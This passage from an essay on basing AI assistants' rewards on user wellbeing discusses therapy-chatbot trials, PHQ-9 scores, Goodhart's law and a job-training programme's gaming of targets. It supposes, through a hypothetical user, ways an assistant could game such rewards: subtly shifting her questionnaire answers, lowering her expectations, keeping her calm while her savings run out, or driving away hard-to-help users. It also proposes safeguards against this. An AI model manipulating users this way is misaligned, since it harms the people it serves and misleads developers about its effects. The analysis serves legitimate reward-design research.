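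Warmth towards the chatbot could have a similar effect. One student in the Woebot trial wrote, "I love Woebot so much. I hope we can be friends forever." Therabot's users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists. In the Kai trial, students who felt a stronger bond improved more. The bond may help people recover, as many psychologists believe it does in ordinary therapy. But people who get better may also grow fond of whatever they were using, or people who are fond of a chatbot may give more favourable reports. In a pilot study of Ash, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a stronger bond early on was associated with better outcomes. This makes it less likely that the fondness simply came from getting better, but it doesn't rule out favourable reporting. The finding by Zhang and colleagues that sociable chatbots reduced symptoms more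 than task-focused ones is ambiguous in the same way.

Symptom reports can also understate improvement. Woebot's users said it had made them more aware of their emotions. Someone who learns to recognise anxiety may report more of it than before, even while handling it better.

In the Woebot trial, the total symptom score of students who used Woebot fell by about 3 points, but the improvement varied widely between questions. The item on feeling down improved by only 0.14 standard deviations and the one on sleep by 0.12. Restlessness or slowed movement improved by 2.09, which is so large for a four-point question that it may be an error. The fall in the total is therefore not good evidence that the students felt much less sad or slept much better.

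### When the symptom is the problem

Clinicians can reply that low mood is the illness, so relieving it is a benefit in itself, as it is in cognitive therapy or grief support. Among students in the Kai trial who started with depression scores of 10 or higher, a common cut-off for clinical depression, 46.5 per cent scored below 10 after 12 weeks, compared with 14.1 per cent of those on the waiting list. If the students' answers reflect how they felt, the benefit was substantial.

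The reply also makes self-report seem less of a weakness. Nobody else can observe Mara's hopelessness, and a wristband can record her sleep but not whether she wakes up dreading the day. Van Swearingen and colleagues defend their sleep question with evidence that perceived sleep quality predicts wellbeing and psychological functioning better than hours of sleep do. Some of that advantage may arise because a person's general outlook affects how they rate both their sleep and their wellbeing.

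But the reply doesn't help if people's answers have changed more than their feelings. It also applies mainly to people who are ill. The second Mara wasn't depressed, but she might answer "nearly every day" to the question about worrying because her savings really were running out.

### How closely symptoms and functioning move together

Research on older treatments gives some reason to trust symptom scores. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 31 trials, Fritz Renner, Pim Cuijpers and Marcus Huibers found that psychotherapy for depression also improved people's social functioning, by a little under half a standard deviation. Functioning tended to improve more in trials where symptoms fell more. We would expect this if depression keeps people from working and seeing friends.

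The link is weaker for individual patients. In a 2002 study by Robert Hirschfeld and colleagues, people with chronic depression received the antidepressant nefazodone, psychotherapy or both. The patients' work and social lives improved more slowly than their symptoms, and the two improvements were only moderately correlated. A correlation of 0.5, for example, would mean that changes in symptoms accounted for a quarter (0.5²) of the variation in how much patients' functioning improved. Because functioning can improve more slowly than symptoms, a chatbot trial that ends after two or four weeks could find a real reduction in symptoms before much else had changed.

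Like the studies of happiness and later success, much of this research relied on self-reports, which may make the link look stronger than it is. It still supports using the PHQ-9 to compare ordinary treatments. When a therapist helps a depressed patient and the score falls, the patient's life has often improved too, or soon will.

### Training a chatbot to lower the score

The PHQ-9 would not necessarily make a safe reward. Researchers validated it against clinicians' diagnoses when no system was learning how to change the answers, so its scores may stop tracking depression once an AI is trained to improve them.

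The table compares two versions of a chatbot that lower the score in different ways, using invented numbers.

| | Change in symptoms | Change in reporting | Change in PHQ-9 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | −3.0 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Second version | −1.0 | −4.0 | −5.0 |

If researchers tested only the first version, they would find that 86 per cent of the fall in the score reflected a real reduction in symptoms, and could reasonably call the score valid. But training on the score would favour the second version, which is a third as effective at treating depression. It could lower Mara's score without telling her to lie, by remarking now and then that everyone gets tired, or that one bad evening doesn't make a bad day. If she then answered "several days" instead of "more than half the days" on four items, her score would fall by 4 points.

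The PHQ-9 has no question about money or friends. A chatbot rewarded for lowering PHQ-9 scores could therefore keep a user calm while her savings ran out, and it would lose no reward until the consequences made her feel worse.

The main trials don't address this risk, because published accounts of these chatbots don't describe training them to lower the scores that researchers later used to evaluate them. Woebot followed the same decision tree throughout its trial. Therabot learned from conversations that its developers had written to reflect good therapeutic practice, and Kai's developers used simulations designed by clinicians. But some companies are moving towards rewards based on health. Van Swearingen and colleagues say a defining feature of purpose-built mental-health AI is reinforcement learning that uses signals of "health improvement and clinical appropriateness", in addition to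 or instead of how much people use or like it. That is a better goal than keeping people on the app, but whether it is safe depends on how a company measures health improvement.

Researchers could test the risk directly. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports a double-blind trial in which 160 people used either a generative version of Woebot or a scripted one, so participants can be kept from knowing which chatbot they have. In a similar trial, one group could use an ordinary therapy chatbot and the other a version trained to lower PHQ-9 scores. Clinicians who didn't know which chatbot each person had used would interview both groups, and researchers would record sleep and days off work. If the trained version lowered PHQ-9 scores but improved nothing else, it would probably have learned to change people's answers more than their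 health.

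## Rewarding objective life outcomes instead of reported wellbeing

Developers could base an assistant's reward on facts about people's lives instead of their answers to questionnaires. For Mara, these might include her employment record, income, health records, sleep measured by a wristband, hours with friends, results on skills tests, or progress towards goals she set beforehand. The assistant would then get no reward for persuading her not to mind being unemployed.

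### Where a list of indicators could come from

Rewarding objective outcomes requires deciding which facts about a person's life count. Sen and Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which judges how well people live by what they are able to do and be. A capability is a real opportunity, and a functioning is what someone actually does or is. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the one who is fasting has the option to eat.

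Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and imagination, emotions, practical reason, affiliation with others, relations with other species, play, and control over one's environment. Sen declines to set a fixed list because he thinks people should decide what matters through public discussion.

Official statistics are closer to something a developer could collect. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tracks wellbeing in eleven areas. They are income and wealth, work and job quality, housing, health, knowledge and skills, the environment, safety, work-life balance, social connections, civic engagement, and subjective wellbeing, which still relies on people's own reports.

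Records mostly capture functionings, meaning what a person does and is. If an assistant frightened Mara into taking a warehouse job, her employment record would look the same as if she had chosen it from three offers.

Anderson and colleagues mention less regret, more progress towards goals, better self-regulation, better relationships and more accurate beliefs as long-term outcomes. Only the user can report regret, but an outsider could compare Mara's beliefs with the facts.

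### How an assistant could raise each indicator

| Indicator | How to raise it without improving Mara's life | What it takes besides talking to her |
|---|---|---|
| Employment record | Push her into the first job available, however unsuitable | An employer has to hire her |
| Income | Urge her to work nights and weekends until she has no time for anything else | An employer has to pay her |
| Health record with few new problems | Discourage her from seeing a doctor, so that nobody diagnoses anything | Nothing |
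| Sleep recorded by a wristband | Encourage her to lie still in bed all morning, which the wristband may count as sleep | She has to stay in bed |
| Time with friends | Fill her week with people she barely knows and doesn't enjoy seeing | Other people have to turn up |
| Goals completed | Help her replace "find a job I like" with "send two applications" | Nothing, if she can change her goals |

Most of these outcomes are harder to change by talk alone than a life-satisfaction score. But rewarding them doesn't remove the incentive to influence Mara's standards. An assistant rewarded for her employment would have a reason to lower her expectations of a job rather than of life. It could persuade her that someone in her position can't be choosy, and she would then accept a job she should have refused.

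Skills are a promising target if people are tested without the assistant. Denton and colleagues cite research in which people who used AI to cover a gap in their skills felt more competent than they were. They also cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. Good accounts produced with the assistant's help would be weak evidence that Mara could do bookkeeping. A supervised test would be better evidence, though the assistant could still drill her on likely questions and neglect the rest of the subject.

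### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and a job-training programme

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), the law began as a point about monetary policy. Under Campbell's law, which concerns social statistics, the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor.

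*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) lists selection, causal intervention and adversarial behaviour as ways a measure can fail. A company that releases the assistant whose users have the highest employment rate may be selecting the one that happened to have the most employable users. The assistant may intervene on the number directly, as in the table. Others with their own aims, such as a recruitment agency that earns a fee for every placement, may exploit the measure.

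A US job training programme set up under a 1982 act illustrates both laws, with an indicator much like Mara's employment record. More than 620 local centres trained people on low incomes. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes how the Department of Labor judged these centres largely by the share of trainees who had a job on the day their centre closed their case. Centres that did well against their targets received modest budget increases.

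Staff could choose when to close a case. Under an earlier programme, some trainees had stayed enrolled for two or three years after their last contact with it. The department therefore told centres to close a case once a trainee had gone 90 days without training.

On average, the centres immediately closed the case of anyone who had a job on the last day of training, before the person could lose it. They kept other cases open until the trainee found work or the 90 days ran out. Courty and Marschke estimate that employment rates would have been 20 per cent lower if centres had reported them on the last day of training. For example, a centre that reported 60 per cent would have reported 48 per cent.

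Centres also carried unemployed trainees from one financial year into the next when that would help the centres win an award. The centres that manipulated timing most had the smallest gains in trainees' earnings. Courty and Marschke think that watching for the best moment to close each case took resources away from training. Another possible explanation is that badly run centres were both worse at training and more inclined to manipulate the figures, but the finding fits Campbell's law.

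In 1990 the department switched to measuring employment and wages three months after a case closed. When Courty and Marschke surveyed administrators, nine of the eleven who answered this part said their staff had started following trainees through those three months. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and staff pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. Much of this probably helped. But all the administrators said they stopped offering job placement or counselling, and stopped contacting trainees, after the third month.

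Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, checked whether the short-term measures tracked the programme's real benefits. They used a trial that randomly assigned applicants to receive training or not. For 43 overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and education, they compared the short-term results with the effect of training on employment and earnings over 18 and 30 months. The correlation was essentially zero, and some of the relationships were negative. One exception was men's employment three months after the programme, which had some positive relationship with their later earnings gains.

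There are explanations other than manipulation. The department counted every trainee who had a job as a success, including those who would have found work without the training. Training can also lead to further study, which lowers earnings at first and raises them later. If Mara began a nursing course, her employment record would make the assistant look like a failure for years.

Rewarding outcomes can also affect who gets help. Heckman and colleagues define cream skimming as choosing people who will help to meet short-term targets over those who would benefit most in the long run. Koning and Heinrich (2013), in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, describe "parking", or doing little for clients with the worst prospects. Barnow and Smith (2004) review the evidence in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* and conclude that most of it shows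 performance systems encouraging cream skimming and strategic behaviour without increasing the average benefit of training.

The damage from cream skimming may be limited. Heckman and colleagues found that it made little difference to the programme's overall efficiency. At a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers even favoured applicants with poor prospects, despite incentives to do the opposite. Developers couldn't rely on an assistant to do the same. If they counted only users who stayed for six months, training could reward replies that drove away people who were unlikely to find work. Counting everyone who started would remove the advantage of driving those people away.

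The harm from pursuing a flawed target depends partly on how hard a system pursues it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares how often the true goal takes extreme values with how often the error in the measure does. If extreme values of the goal are more common, optimising the measure remains useful. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. This is worrying for an employment reward because excellent jobs for Mara are scarce, and many unsuitable ones may count just as much.

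### How closely life conditions match people's own ratings

Even accurate records can differ from what people say about their lives. Tan, Kraus and colleagues, in *The Association Between Objective and Subjective Socioeconomic Status and Subjective Well-Being* (2020), combined 357 studies of about 2.35 million people. Happiness and life satisfaction had a correlation of 0.23 with income, 0.12 with education, and 0.16 with the two kinds of status together. With a correlation of 0.16, about 58 per cent of the higher-status half of a population would be in the happier half.

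Tan and colleagues cite correlations of 0.60 to 0.84 between countries' wealth and their average wellbeing, far higher than the correlations among individuals in the same country. National figures can therefore make wealth seem more closely tied to individual wellbeing than it is.

A longer list of conditions predicts life satisfaction better, but still leaves most of the variation unexplained. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) analysed surveys of more than a million people in Germany, the UK and the United States. A standard set of facts, including age, health, income and employment, predicted between 10 and 14 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction. Using almost everything in the surveys raised this to about 30 per cent at most. No employer or clinic could supply some of the added information, such as personality and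 people's views of their relationships and neighbourhoods.

Part of the remaining variation is noise, because people give different answers when researchers ask them the same question again. Oparina and colleagues estimate that 30 per cent is about half of the variation that anyone could predict. These figures compare different people, so they don't measure how much a job would change Mara's rating, but they do show that a system could do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

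Which measure is wrong depends on the theory of wellbeing, but records of life outcomes clearly miss some people whose problem is how they feel. An assistant rewarded for income and social contact would have little reason to help the depressed Mara feel better unless her depression was keeping her from her interview or her friends. *Hidden low wellbeing among high-achieving students* examines teenagers who do well at school but rate their lives 4 or lower out of 10. A reward based on test results would count these teenagers as successes.

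### Whose idea of a good life, and whose data

Rewarding an assistant when its users are employed assumes that paid work is good for everyone. The reward would fall if someone left a job to look after a dying parent or retired early to paint, so training could teach the assistant to talk people out of these choices. Denton and colleagues point out that standards of wellbeing vary between cultures. They want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and according to which values.

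The capability approach offers a partial answer because, under it, an opportunity has value whether or not the person takes it. Developers could reward an assistant for the job offers Mara receives, leaving her free to turn them down. But the assistant could then collect offers she would never accept.

Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism mainly by giving users choices. Users would opt in to a wellbeing mode and choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. They could overrule the assistant or leave the mode, and companies would disclose what each mode optimises for.

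This would protect Mara from an assistant that nags her about work when she only wants a recipe. It would help less if the coach's training rewarded employment for every user, because choosing the coach would then mean accepting its developers' view of success. Letting users choose the outcomes as well as the role would be better, and closer to what Laukkonen and colleagues call user-authored flourishing.

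Privacy is a harder problem, because a company might need Mara's payslips, medical history, sleep data and location to measure the outcomes in the table. Measuring her time with friends would also mean collecting data about the friends, who may not have agreed to it.

Anderson and colleagues accept that long-term measurement could encourage surveillance. They propose collecting as little data as possible, only from people who opt in, and building in privacy protections from the start. They also argue that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect users' lives without anyone auditing the results.

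That comparison is a fair criticism of current practice, but engagement data comes from the app itself, while an employment reward requires information from the rest of Mara's life. There is also some tension within the proposal, because Anderson and colleagues want a wellbeing mode to watch for signs such as growing distress or disrupted sleep and work. Asking Mara how she is doing would be much less intrusive than checking. Developers who want measures that an assistant cannot easily influence through conversation will often have to collect more data.

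A company could make measuring outcomes less intrusive by using averages. To find out whether its users earn more, for example, it could send a tax office lists of about ten users each, labelled with random letters. The office could remove one person at random from each list and return only the average income of the others. The company could then compare groups without seeing anyone's income, but it couldn't use the averages to score an individual conversation.

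### Combining reports with records

Self-reports of wellbeing and records of life outcomes fail in different ways, so developers could use one to check the other. The table compares four additions to a simple reward and lists the forms of influence that each would stop rewarding.

| Addition | What it closes off | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's rating and her life conditions must both improve | Making her content while nothing else changes, or pushing her into a job that makes her miserable | Pushing her into a bad job and persuading her to be content with it |
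| People who know her also report on how she is doing | Changing only her private standards or how she uses the rating scale | Coaching her to seem cheerful |
| Someone records her goals before she uses the assistant | Replacing her goals with easier ones | Pressing her to pursue a goal she has outgrown |
| Developers compare users with a randomly chosen group who don't have the assistant | Taking credit for improvements that would have happened anyway | Anything that moves the measure itself |

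For both kinds of measure to matter, developers have to combine them in the right way. Averaging them would let a large rise in Mara's rating make up for no change in her life. A stricter rule rewards whichever change is smaller:

reward = min(change in rating, change in life conditions)

Here are some invented changes, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What the assistant does | Rating | Life conditions | Average | Smaller change |
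|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers her expectations | +3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Pushes her into a full-time job she hates | −1 | +3 | 1 | −1 |
| Helps her find a part-time job that suits her | +2 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pushes her into the full-time job and persuades her to be content with it | +3 | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Comforts the depressed Mara, whose circumstances were already good | +3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The stricter rule gives no reward for lowering Mara's expectations or for pushing her into a job she hates, unless the assistant does both. It also gives no reward for comforting Mara when she is depressed, although comfort might be what she needs. Developers could make an exception when a clinician confirms that someone is depressed, or count recovery from depression as a change in life conditions. They could also ask Mara for her rating after telling her what the assistant had done, or after she has gone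 a month without using it.

Developers could also check whether Mara's beliefs have become more accurate, for example by asking her how many weeks her savings will last and comparing her answer with her bank statement. This would penalise an assistant for reassuring her if she really was running out of money, and reward it for correcting her if she was worried without reason. It would not detect a change in her standards, and somebody would have to see her bank statement.

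Mara's sister could report whether Mara seems well, sees people and gets things done. The assistant would find it hard to influence this report directly, but much of what her sister knows comes from Mara. If the assistant encouraged Mara to keep her worries to herself, her sister's report might become more positive too. Her sister may also have her own reasons to want Mara back at work, especially if she is helping Mara with the rent. And the people most at risk from a soothing assistant may have nobody to report on them.

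Recording goals in advance lets users define success for themselves, which partly answers the objection about paternalism. Users have to record their goals before the assistant has influenced them, preferably in a conversation with someone other than the assistant. This is a form of initial reward, so it can hold people to aims they no longer have. Mara could revise her goals every few months with an independent adviser, but the assistant would have had those months to influence what she told the adviser.

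Users' lives can also improve for reasons unrelated to the assistant. If half of Mara's fellow users find work, the cause may be an improving local economy. A randomly chosen comparison group would help separate the assistant's effect from such causes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in employment from 50 to 55 per cent, a company would need about 1,560 people in each group. That is a small number for a popular chatbot, though many people in the comparison group might use another chatbot instead.

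The larger drawback is the wait for results. According to Courty and Marschke, the randomised evaluation of the job-training programme covered only 16 centres, took seven years and cost more than $21 million by one estimate. A chatbot company could work faster, but it would still learn only whether one version of the assistant did better than none, not which replies helped. Comparison groups are therefore more useful for deciding whether to release an assistant than for training it reply by reply.

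Developers could also check whether an indicator becomes less accurate once it is rewarded. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose measuring the correlation between an indicator and the true goal before and after people are rewarded for the indicator. A fall in the correlation is a sign of gaming, and they found evidence consistent with this in a public organisation. For Mara's assistant, developers could interview a sample of users in depth about their work and compare the interviews with the employment records, before and after training on those records. They would have to keep the interviews out of the reward, or the assistant could learn to influence what users told the interviewer.
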